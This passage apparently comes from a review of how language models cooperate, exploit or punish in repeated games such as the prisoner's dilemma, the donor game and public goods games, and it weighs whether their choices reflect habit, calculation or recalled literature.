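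Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "particularly unforgiving and selfish" in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. When its partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, scored nothing, and then defected for the rest of the game. It finished with 90 points and the program with 10. GPT-4 behaved the same way when the order of the options, the letters, the cover story or the length of the game changed, and with nearly all the changes of currency.

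GPT-4's play is better described as unforgiving than selfish. Against a program that always cooperated, it cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, though constant defection would have earned 100. It also cooperated throughout when it played itself. A player who cared only about points would have defected at least in the tenth round, which GPT-4 had been told was the last. GPT-4 exploited partners only after they had defected, a strategy known as grim trigger. This behavior could come from a norm of returning like for like, or from the large literature that uses grim trigger as a standard example. In further tests, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the probability of another round, which makes it even less likely that it was calculating future advantage.

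Two additions to the prompt changed how GPT-4 treated the program that defected once. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, the most profitable reply. So it could exploit a cooperative partner when told what that partner would do. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again in the third round.

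People also forgive more readily when they know that a defection may have been an accident. In a game with no fixed end, this can be good strategy because endless retaliation over an accident hurts both players. In a game that both players know will end after ten rounds, a purely self-interested player would defect whether or not the first defection was an accident. The return to cooperation therefore looks more like following a norm of excusing accidents than like calculation. Concern for the partner explains the pattern less well, since the partner's nine cooperative moves did not restore cooperation until the prompt included an excuse for the defection.

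Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own. They tested this in the prisoner's dilemma with 195 people, who each played ten rounds against GPT-4 with or without the prediction step. Prediction slightly raised the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated but did not detectably change what the people earned. An agent that cooperates whenever it expects cooperation would respond this way, but it could do so out of fairness or simple imitation.

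A high cooperation rate does not necessarily show generosity, as the older models in the study illustrate. Llama 2 70B and text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, cooperated in every round with every partner, even though each ended with zero points against the program that always defected. Continuing to cooperate at their own expense fits the definition of a moral motive, but so would their choices fit a fixed preference for the letter J, which stood for cooperation. Both models also chose J almost every time in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players gain only by choosing the same option but disagree about which one they prefer. They did so whether or not J was the option that paid them more. A preference for J would explain the results of both games without any tendency to cooperate.

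### Opponents that cooperate at random

Akata and colleagues' games were short, and a model that fails to follow the game can look either kind or cruel. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) addressed both problems by running games of 100 rounds, repeating each condition 100 times, and questioning the models about the game. For example, they asked for the lowest payoff a player could get in one round, player A's move in round 5, and player B's current points total. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered most questions with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy. Llama 2 did much worse on totals until the prompt stated them, because it could not reliably add up the points.

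The checks did not detect that Llama 2's behavior depended on how much history the prompt contained. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 took about five to ten rounds to settle on defection, which is as long as many earlier experiments lasted. It kept defecting if the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after the fiftieth round. This return is more likely due to the causes Fontana and colleagues suggest, a bias toward positive words and difficulty using a long prompt, than to the saintliness it might suggest in a person. The researchers therefore showed all three models only the last ten rounds.

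In the main experiment the opponent cooperated at random, with a fixed probability that varied between conditions, and the prompt told the models to get the highest possible number of points in the long run. The three models reacted differently:

| Model | Opponent that mostly defects | Opponent that mostly cooperates | Opponent that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | almost no cooperation | cooperation rises steeply once the opponent cooperates about two-thirds of the time | mostly cooperates |
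| Llama 3 | little cooperation | still below 30% | close to 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20–40% | rises gradually | high, but not full cooperation |

An opponent that chooses at random ignores what the other player does, so cooperating with it cannot make it cooperate more later. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an opponent that cooperates 80 per cent of the time, cooperating earns an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points a round, and defecting earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 therefore lost points whenever they cooperated with friendly opponents, even though they had been instructed to collect points. This seems to favour a cooperative habit as the explanation, but the models did not know that their opponent was choosing at random. A self-interested player who thought the opponent usually returned cooperation and sometimes forgot to would also have reason to keep cooperating.

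Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time against opponents that cooperated nine times in ten, but nearly 100 per cent of the time against opponents that always cooperated. Fontana and colleagues call the model strategic and exploitative, but grim trigger, the strategy that best matched its moves, would produce the same pattern without any attempt to exploit the opponent. A grim-trigger player never defects first, but once its opponent defects, it defects for the rest of the game. If the opponent defects with probability 0.1 in each round, its first defection comes in the tenth round on average, so over 100 rounds the grim-trigger player cooperates only about 10 per cent of the time. If the opponent never defects, the same player cooperates in all 100 rounds.

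One of the study's measures has the same weakness. It counts a defection as unprovoked if the opponent cooperated in the previous round, so a player still punishing a defection from twenty rounds ago scores as a troublemaker. Llama 3's cooperation rate would be low whether it was exploiting its opponents or retaliating for old defections, and neither would look much like concern for the other player.

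### Written strategies and tournaments

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Richard Willis and colleagues asked models to write complete strategies instead of choosing one move at a time. They requested aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then had these compete in simulated populations where the more successful ones spread. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended on which model wrote them. Pal and colleagues later elicited strategies from five models by asking for the next move after each possible outcome.

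One advantage of a written strategy over a record of moves is that it covers situations that never arise in play. If two players always cooperate with each other, their moves don't show how either would treat a defector, but their written strategies would. The method also makes recall most likely, because asking for a strategy in this game resembles asking for a summary of what textbooks recommend.

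*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) reports a tournament between language models and 240 strategies from the research literature. Recall is an even greater worry here, because the prompt announced "an iterated prisoner's dilemma game" and named the options "cooperate" and "defect". The payoffs were also Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the opponents included strategies submitted to his tournaments. Games lasted either 50 rounds, which both players knew, or an unknown number, with a 5 per cent chance of stopping after each round. Each pairing played 20 times.

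Singh and colleagues report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, and that they were nice (they didn't defect first), provocable (they retaliated) and generous. Axelrod's readers associate these traits with winning, so a model that reproduced the literature would show them. A strategic agent would too, at least in games without a known end, because cooperating with a reciprocator yields a high payoff when the continuation probability is 0.95. But the models also won many matches, which tit-for-tat can't do because it never outscores the player it is copying. They must therefore have exploited weaker opponents to some extent.

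The study is weak evidence for anything finer than that. Its main text does not name the models, and it compares them with only ten people. It also reports the result inconsistently. According to the abstract, models adapted to a change in the opponent's strategy at least about as fast as people, but according to the introduction, they adapted more slowly. In the results, models took 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4. The text also states that people sustained more cooperation in the long run, but the figures after a change of strategy are 62 per cent for people and 67 for the models. If the payoffs are averages per round, they are inconsistent with the cooperation rates. Against opponents that kept to one strategy, people reportedly cooperated 78.5 per cent of the time and earned 4.12, but a player who cooperates that often can average at most 0.785 × 3 + 0.215 × 5, or about 3.4.

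### Comparing models with people

The title *Nicer Than Humans* rests on an indirect comparison, because no people played against Fontana and colleagues' random opponents. The human data come from earlier experiments in which people played one another, and a short expected game and a large temptation to defect discouraged cooperation. In those conditions, between 70 and 90 per cent of human strategies were closest to constant defection. Fontana and colleagues compare this with the models' behaviour towards opponents that usually defected, where the models' play resembled grim trigger, which begins with cooperation. But a game that will probably end soon and a partner who usually defects are different reasons not to cooperate. People learned from the instructions, before their first choice, that the game would probably be short, whereas the models could learn only by playing that their opponents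 usually defected. It is therefore not surprising that the models started more cooperatively.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity* (2026) found that agents can match people at the level of the group without matching them as individuals. The agents' overall cooperation resembled that of people, while their individual behaviour did not. This is easy to produce, because a cooperation rate depends on the partners as well as on the rule a player follows. The table gives the long-run rates for three simple rules:

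| Rule | Partner cooperates at random half the time | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 100% | first round only |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The three rules can't be told apart by their cooperation rates against the random partner. Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift also match when the partner always cooperates, and differ only when it always defects. Tit-for-tat then stops cooperating, while win-stay-lose-shift alternates between cooperating and defecting. An experiment that averages over many partners, or lets players choose their own, can hide these differences.

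The selfish personas in Phelps and Russell cooperated 41 per cent of the time across the four scripted partners. A perfectly selfish player that knew which partner it had would cooperate at almost the same rate, in 10 of 24 choices, or 41.7 per cent. It would never cooperate with the partner that always cooperated or the one that always defected, since neither would react. With either version of tit-for-tat, it would cooperate for five rounds to keep the partner cooperative, then defect in the sixth and last.

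The selfish personas' average cooperation matched that of a perfectly selfish player only by coincidence. In the two earlier releases of GPT-3.5, they cooperated more with a partner that always cooperated than with a tit-for-tat player that opened with defection. A perfectly selfish player would do the reverse, exploiting the first and cooperating with the second to win its cooperation. In the newest release, the partner made no clear difference to how much the personas cooperated. Their choices followed some other rule, perhaps a tendency to return kindness that the word "selfish" had weakened but not removed.

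Matching human play would be no better as evidence of motive, because a human average mixes people who cooperate for gain with people who feel bound to return cooperation. Sending the same prompt to one model a hundred times produces a hundred samples of a single system, and their average may match the human average even if no sample resembles either kind of person. Even a model that reproduced every human response, with each partner and in each round, might have learned the responses from text without the reasons people had for them.

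## Does cooperation grow over generations of agents in the donor game?

Most language-model agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma start each game with nothing carried over from earlier ones. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, new agents read the strategies of the richest agents from the previous generation. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave away more over the generations, but only in three of five runs. Agents built on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those built on GPT-4o gave little at first and even less later. All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones.

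Generosity could grow because agents work out that giving benefits them. It could also grow because selection favours generous strategies that agents wrote for other reasons, or because each new agent brings a generous habit from training. The experiment's design makes these explanations hard to tell apart.

### From one generation to the next

Vallinder and Hughes use "culture" to mean any information that people pass on to one another and that can affect their behaviour. Culture evolves when it varies and some variants spread more than others.

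A run begins with twelve agents built on the same model. Each reads the rules and writes a one-sentence strategy. The strategies vary, even though the prompts are nearly identical, because Vallinder and Hughes set the model to choose its words partly at random.

The agents then play twelve rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. Before each donation, the prompt repeats the donor's strategy and lists both players' resources, along with a "trace" of up to three earlier donations. If Ann is about to receive, the donor sees what share of her resources Ann gave Ben in the previous round, what share Ben gave Carla in the round before, and what share Carla gave someone else before that. The trace includes only one of Ann's own donations. Ben's donation helps the donor judge Ann's, because Ann may have been justified in giving Ben little if he had given little himself.

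In the selection step, the six richest agents survive after twelve rounds. Whoever receives in the last round has an advantage, so Vallinder and Hughes run the game twice in each generation, with each agent receiving last once, and average the scores. In the transmission step, six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, along with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." The cycle continues for ten generations.

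### What the scores measure

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the agents' average resources after the last round. The maximum is 30,720 units, which agents reach if every donor always gives everything. In the first round, six donors give away all 10 of their units, and each recipient then has 10 + 2 × 10 = 30. The roles then switch, and the agents with 30 units give them all to agents with nothing, who now have 60. The amount doubles in each later round, so after the twelfth, half the agents hold 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units and the other half hold nothing, for an average of 30,720.

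Because gifts compound, this measure greatly magnifies differences in generosity. Suppose every donor gives the same share d in every round. A donor with D units and a recipient with R units end the round with (1 − d)D and R + 2dD, and then switch roles. Repeating this twelve times, with 10 units each at the start, gives:

| Share given in every round | Average resources at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
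| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 55% | 604 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

The models differed in generosity, but by much less than the difference in their wealth suggests. If every agent gives 80 per cent instead of 50, they all end up about fourteen times as rich. In the short version that Vallinder and Hughes published in 2025, the graphs have scales reaching 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Constant donations of a little over 80, 55 and 20 per cent would produce those amounts.

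### How the three models differed

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources over ten generations | rose in three of five runs | rose in several runs, then collapsed | fell slightly in all five |
| Change in donations per generation, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
| Effect of allowing punishment on resources | higher | much lower | little change |
| Encounters with punishment | 0.06% | 14.29% | 1.65% |

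The changes in donations come from each model's most successful run, so they are weak evidence about a typical run. Claude's runs varied widely. The first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three runs that succeeded, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population will end up in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are little support for this, because even if the starting level had no influence, the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting averages one time in ten.

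Cooperation did not grow in some runs, even though they used the same model and rules as the runs where it did. Claude's disposition was therefore not enough to guarantee growing cooperation, and chance differences between the first twelve strategies may have decided the outcome.

### Where the rise could come from

Vallinder and Hughes consider three sources of Claude's rise: generous strategies at the start, selection that favours generous agents, and newcomers who are more generous than the survivors they learn from. A little arithmetic helps to separate the last two. Let m be the average donation in one generation, s the average among its six survivors, and n the average among the six newcomers. If the survivors go on giving as before, the average changes by

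(s − m) + (n − s)/2.

The first term is due to selection and the second to the newcomers. Suppose the old average donation is 54 per cent, and the survivors give 55 per cent on average and the newcomers 58. The new average is 56.5 per cent, a rise of 2.5 points. Selection contributes 1 point of that rise and the newcomers contribute 1.5.

The formula has no term for a generous start, because a generous start alone would make donations high but would not make them rise. But it can set off a rise if the agents' strategies respond to one another. One Claude agent in the first generation decided to give 40 per cent at first and then the average of the donations in the trace plus 10 points. If all twelve agents followed this rule, donations would rise from 40 per cent in the first round to about 99 per cent in the twelfth, without any agent changing its strategy. Still, Claude's first donations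 were not much higher than Gemini's, so the start alone does not explain why the two models diverged.

Selection works against generosity unless other agents reward it, because a donor who gives away 10 units loses them while a rival gains 20. In Claude's best run, the more generous agents tended to survive in six of ten generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect in Claude's run quite weak. If each generation were a coin toss, the more generous agents would be favoured in at least six of ten generations more than a third of the time.

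The newcomers offer the most interesting evidence about motive. In Claude's best run, they were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in GPT-4o's best run they were less generous. Both models had the same rules and the same instruction to modify the advice. If newcomers shown the same advice still moved in opposite directions, the difference would have to come from the models, and so from their training. As the absorbed-norm explanation predicts, a Claude population might then become more generous even if generosity brought no advantage, simply because each new agent made its predecessors' advice kinder.

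Calculation by the agents could produce the same rise in cooperation. The newcomers see the survivors' scores, and a model that reasons well might conclude that giving more would have led to higher scores. In *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an early 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Vallinder points out that cultural changes, unlike genetic mutations, need not be random, because people often change what they have learned with a purpose in mind.

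Vallinder and Hughes describe their evidence about the newcomers as anecdotal. They say a control is missing, which would compare new agents' strategies while the rest of the population stays fixed. An experimenter could show hundreds of new agents the same six strategies and record whether they consistently wrote more generous ones. To help separate habit from calculation, the experimenter could then assign the highest scores to the stingiest strategies. A calculating newcomer should become stingier, whereas one with a generous habit should still write a more generous strategy than those it was shown.

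The short version from 2025 mentions only generous starts and the survival of generous agents. Leaving out the newcomers makes the rise in cooperation look more like adaptation than the evidence supports.

### How much can change without selection

A later experiment shows how misleading such an omission could be. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In one market a wrong answer cost money, and in another the agents paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and Claude created their prompts by rewriting those of successful agents. In a neutral condition there was no money,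 and in each round copies of other agents, also with rewritten prompts, replaced two agents chosen at random.

Over ten runs of each condition, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that punished errors and from 38 to 67 per cent in the neutral condition, where nothing favoured accurate agents. The neutral rise is not statistically significant, and Pilgrim and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out a bias in the rewriting. Taken at face value, it is about half as large as the rise in the market, which a reader would have credited entirely to selection without the neutral condition.

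The experiment shows that selection can change a population whose members have no strategy. The agents never learned how they earned money or that they could go bankrupt, and they received no feedback. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell to 10 per cent because agents that wrote less survived, even though writing less made them worse at arithmetic. Generosity could spread through a population of donors in the same way, but the experiment did not concern cooperation, so it cannot show that Claude's newcomers drifted towards generosity in the donor game.

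### Did the agents reason strategically?

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that strategic considerations drive the increase in cooperation, because the agents' strategies grew more elaborate over the generations. One first-generation Claude agent began by giving 40 per cent, then gave the average of the donations in the trace, kept between 10 and 70 per cent. A tenth-generation agent began with 62 per cent, then gave a weighted average of the trace plus 19 points, with 76 per cent of the weight on the recipient's own last donation. It gave less to anyone who had given under 24 per cent. In the GPT-4o examples, the first donation fell instead, from 20 per cent to 6 per cent in one case and 1 per cent in another.

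Among agents that use the later Claude strategy, giving more does increase an agent's own total. Suppose a donor gives 60 per cent of its resources instead of 50. When it becomes a recipient in the next round, its new partner donates a share that is 0.76 × 10 = 7.6 percentage points larger. Donations double in transfer, so if both agents have 100 units when they donate, the first gives up an extra 10 units and gets an extra 15.2 back. An agent that cared only about its own total should therefore be generous in such a population, and concern for others isn't needed to explain its generosity.

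The prompt set exactly that goal and stated that the best-performing half would continue, so an obedient agent would write a strategy that sounded calculating, whatever its other inclinations. GPT-4o had the same instructions and learned to hoard, which can be just as rational, because a donor gets nothing back in a population where nobody rewards generosity. The two models may have cared equally about other agents but expected different behavior from them.

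Vallinder's trials with GPT-4o complicate this account. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he gave the agents a strategic reason to donate, reminding them that others would cooperate with them later if they cooperated now, but found it surprisingly hard to make them more generous that way. Giving every agent a cooperative personality raised donations considerably, but donations still did not grow over the generations. These trials were unsystematic, and they show more about how GPT-4o responds to prompts than about what it would do unprompted.

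Some details of the Claude strategies are also hard to explain as self-interested calculation. The tenth-generation agent that began with 62 per cent planned to give 7 percentage points more in the last 14 per cent of rounds, when a self-interested player should give less. The rule never took effect, because the agents did not know when the game would end. Another agent planned to reduce its percentages after round 15, but the game lasted only 12 rounds. Both strategies look as if successive agents had added clauses because the prompt told them to modify what they had read. If so, greater complexity is weak evidence of better strategic thinking.

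In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies self-interested agents in donation games, a DeepSeek-V3.1 agent gives an openly strategic argument for donating. It decides to donate because refusing would gain it 1 but give it a bad reputation, which would reduce its later income as a recipient from 5 to 0 per round. By this reasoning, it would stop giving if its reputation were not at stake. The Claude strategies contain instructions for how much to give but no reason for giving.

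### Punishment and reputation

In another version of the donor game, donors could spend some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Such punishment often helps groups of people keep cooperating. Claude populations became richer on average when donors could punish, and more of their runs succeeded. Gemini agents punished in one encounter out of seven and ruined one another.

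Claude's gain is puzzling because its agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, or about four of the 7,200 in five runs of ten generations with two games each. So few punishments are very unlikely to have made five populations richer. The threat of punishment may have been enough, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them too, and responding to that threat would be strategic. Because results vary so much from run to run, luck in the opening strategies is also a plausible cause.

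Vallinder and Hughes also varied the size of the benefit. Whether the recipient received 1.5 or 3 times the donation, cooperation still rose in Claude populations, changed little in Gemini populations and fell in GPT-4o populations. These results don't help identify the motive, because strategic agents and habitual givers could both become more generous at either multiplier. From the second round on, every donor knows the recipient's last donation, so the probability q in the condition qb > c is 1 and reputation can make giving worthwhile. A multiplier below 1 would be more informative, because each gift would make the group as a whole poorer. Continued giving would then suggest a habit that ignores what giving achieves.

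Shortening the trace to a single donation weakened the rise in cooperation among Claude agents and removed the small rise among Gemini agents. The longer trace may help agents recognise justified refusals, or it may only give them more information about how generous the population is. Hughes favours the second explanation, based on preliminary experiments he describes in The Cognitive Revolution. In these, Claude agents seemed to punish an agent equally whether it had refused to donate to a defector or had simply kept its money. If that holds up, they were responding to low donations with low donations, without distinguishing fairness from greed.

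The interview also covers a mixed society with equal numbers of agents from each model, which ended only slightly richer than a society of GPT-4o agents and declined a little over time. Vallinder thinks the stingier agents first took advantage of the generous ones, who then adjusted. He had not tested whether a few GPT-4o agents could spoil an established Claude society, but he expected the Claude agents to stop giving to them.

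### Other ways of passing on a strategy

How strategies pass between agents can affect the result. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) adapted a game by Axelrod in which players can cheat on a test and others can give up points to punish them. Seven GPT-4 agents received scores from 1 to 7 for boldness and vengefulness. In each of 40 rounds of selection, the two most successful agents were copied twice and the middle three once, and then one trait of one agent was changed to a random value. Average boldness and vengefulness circled around the middle of the scale, and moderately vengeful agents eliminated cheating.

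Horiguchi and colleagues infer that balancing the two traits helps agents survive. But a random number between 1 and 7 averages 4, so the mutations alone would pull a population towards the middle. When they replaced the numbers with short personality descriptions, which GPT-4 rephrased between generations, cheaters soon disappeared in two of the five trials, but much of the population kept cheating in another.

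In groups where almost everyone cheated, the agents sometimes punished those who punished cheating, on the grounds that this disturbed order. They were enforcing a norm that protected cheats. A model that readily adopts whatever norms its group enforces may therefore cooperate in one group and help suppress cooperation in another, which we would not expect from an agent that cooperates for others' sake.

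*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) presents a game about a shared stock of fish that recovers between harvests. The agents received no payoff table, partly because a model that sees one might retrieve a familiar strategy from its training text. They had to learn from their own catches and those of others. Each group began with altruistic norms (such as preserving the lake for future generations), selfish norms, or a mixture. The simulation ended when the stock collapsed, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

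In these groups, learning from richer peers did little by itself to prolong survival. Groups that could only learn from peers lasted 17.6 rounds on average, compared with 16.2 for groups that had neither information about peers nor a common rule. Groups that voted on a common rule but had no information about peers lasted 27.1 rounds, and 38.2 if they had started with selfish norms. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents who copy short-term winners can spread overfishing. Their experiment has no successive generations, so it does not repeat Vallinder and Hughes's test. Survival is also not clear evidence of kindness, because some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic norms caught too little and starved when stocks grew quickly.

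Selection can also eliminate cooperation that agents are able to produce. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write fixed strategies, half under instructions to be altruistic or public-spirited and half under instructions to be selfish. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever earned more. The models did not rewrite the strategies between generations, so the kind of drift seen among Claude's newcomers could not occur. In larger groups, the selfish strategies took over and left everyone badly off.

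This is unsurprising given the payoffs. In their public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back 2/n of it in a group of n, which is half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players see how many others cooperated but not who did, so unlike donors in Vallinder and Hughes's game, they can't withhold help only from free riders. The result may differ in smaller populations. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a cooperative bias persisted among newer models' strategies for the prisoner's dilemma in populations of twelve. It leaves open whether population size or the selection method explains the contrast with Willis and colleagues' earlier findings.

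These studies infer what agents have adopted mainly from what they do. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, object that the same level of cooperation may come from shared expectations, strategy or imitation. In their public goods game, they privately asked agents built on four small models what a typical member contributes and what a member ought to contribute. Agents who had given less than they said one ought to give tended to give more in the next round. This is closer to evidence of a norm than rising donations are, but asking the questions itself raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units out of 10, depending on the model. Muralidharan and colleagues included each agent's answers in its later prompts, so an agent that contributed more may have been trying to be consistent with its earlier answers.

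## Do reasoning models contribute less to public goods, and why?

Making agents reason before they choose can lower their contributions, even though asking them what they ought to contribute can raise them. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) put GPT-4o in a group of four players with 100 points each. It could keep its points or contribute them all to a project that doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the four. A contributor therefore gets back 50 of its 100 points, and each of the other three gains 50.

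When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it first had to write out its reasoning in steps, it cooperated far less. Most of the cooperation was gone by five or six steps, and with 15 steps it contributed in only 33 per cent of trials. In one trial, GPT-4o set itself five steps and made the last one to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not told it to pursue its own interest.

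In a second test, GPT-4o answered, was told to reflect on its answer and consider the outcomes, and then answered again. Cooperation fell by 57.7 per cent. This is weaker evidence about reasoning, because being asked to answer again may suggest that the first answer was wrong, and the first answer was nearly always to contribute.

The starting rate of 96 per cent also depends on the prompt. The game was one-shot, but the prompt described "future interaction" as uncertain, so a strategic agent could have contributed in case the group met again. In Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperative option was to "give 100 points to your partner", GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials. GPT-4o never cooperated in the one-shot game run by Pal and colleagues, who labelled the options with letters and ruled out further interaction.

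### Four pairs of models

Li and Shirado then compared models that answer immediately with reasoning models from the same developer, running each game 100 times per model. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players started with 100 points, and each received double the points the other gave away. In the dictator game, the model divided 100 points between itself and a partner who had none.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Contributed to the public good | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the dictator game |
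|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41% → 32% |

Reasoning models gave less in every game, but the size of the difference varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated very little even without reasoning, so not all non-reasoning models cooperate at a high rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed when its reasoning feature was switched on. This is the most informative of the four comparisons because it uses a single model. The models in each of the other pairs may also differ in their training, although Li and Shirado assume they have common foundations.

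The dictator game suggests that the reasoning models are not simply selfish. They gave away 28 to 42 per cent on average, although nobody could give anything back. People typically give 20 to 30 per cent, according to the supplement to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In another of Li and Shirado's games, the model saw one participant take points from another and could give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker. An agent that cared only about its own points would never do this. DeepSeek-R1, which never contributed to the public good, did so in all 100 trials. o1 did so in 59, compared with 98 for GPT-4o.

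Concern for the other player does not explain DeepSeek-R1's choices well either. In the prisoner's dilemma, R1 gave nothing, even though giving up 100 points would have earned its partner 200. In the dictator game, it gave 28 points, even though each was worth only one point to the recipient. A sense of fair division could explain this difference, since the recipient in the dictator game starts with nothing, while the partner in the prisoner's dilemma starts with as many points as R1 and may keep them. R1 could also be recalling material from its training, since textbooks recommend defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, while dictator game experiments are known for showing that people share.

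### Mixed groups over ten rounds

Li and Shirado also tested groups of four agents with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, from all GPT-4o to all o1. Each type of group played 100 ten-round games, and the agents did not know how many rounds there would be. The all-GPT-4o groups kept contributing almost always, while the all-o1 groups contributed about 20 per cent of the time.

After ten rounds, average earnings were 3,932 points for the GPT-4o groups and 740 for the o1 groups. These figures match how much more a whole group earns by contributing than by keeping all its points. Each contribution of 100 points is doubled, so the group gains 100. Four players can make a total of 40 contributions in ten rounds, so the maximum gain is 4,000. The GPT-4o groups reached 98 per cent of this maximum and the o1 groups 18.5 per cent.

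In mixed groups the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents because they kept their own points and also received a share of what others contributed. But the more o1 agents a group contained, the less everyone earned. In groups with two of each, the GPT-4o agents initially contributed 95 per cent of the time and the o1 agents 20 per cent, and the group's overall contribution rate ended below 50 per cent.

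The two models' contributions also converged. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, so its cooperation depended on what other players did. The o1 agents contributed more when they played with GPT-4o. A selfish agent might do this to keep the others contributing, but Li and Shirado compare it to the bandwagon effect, people's tendency to do what those around them do. GPT-4o's decline could also be imitation, or it could be retaliation against free riders.

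### Rewards, punishments and a choice of group

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without these sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pool. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or to take three away. Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had used a similar design with people in 2006.

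| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
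| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The four non-reasoning models, from Llama to GPT-4o in the table, reached and kept high levels of cooperation. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions declined towards zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed about 10 tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between contributing and holding back.

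Only o1-mini clearly fits the paper's subtitle, which describes reasoning models as becoming free riders. It contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions, while o3-mini at medium effort never contributed so little. o3-mini's contributions also rose with its reasoning effort, whereas GPT-4o's fell when it wrote more steps. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and the others are averages of five runs. Because the seven agents in a run react to one another for 15 rounds, their 105 decisions are not independent, and a single run is close to a single observation.

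All the models, including the non-reasoning ones, had to justify their decisions, so having to give reasons was not enough to make GPT-4o or Llama stop contributing.

Every model also enforced cooperation more often by rewarding than by punishing, whereas people did the reverse. An agent that wanted the group to be rich would prefer rewards, because a reward only moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens in all. An agent with a trained habit of approving of others would prefer rewards too. Cooperative groups may have favored rewards partly because they had nobody to punish, but o1-mini also preferred rewards, even though most of its decisions were free riding. In the single run of o3-mini at high effort, which came closest to the human ratio, agents earned an average of about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if they had neither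 contributed nor punished.

### Fast and slow decisions in people

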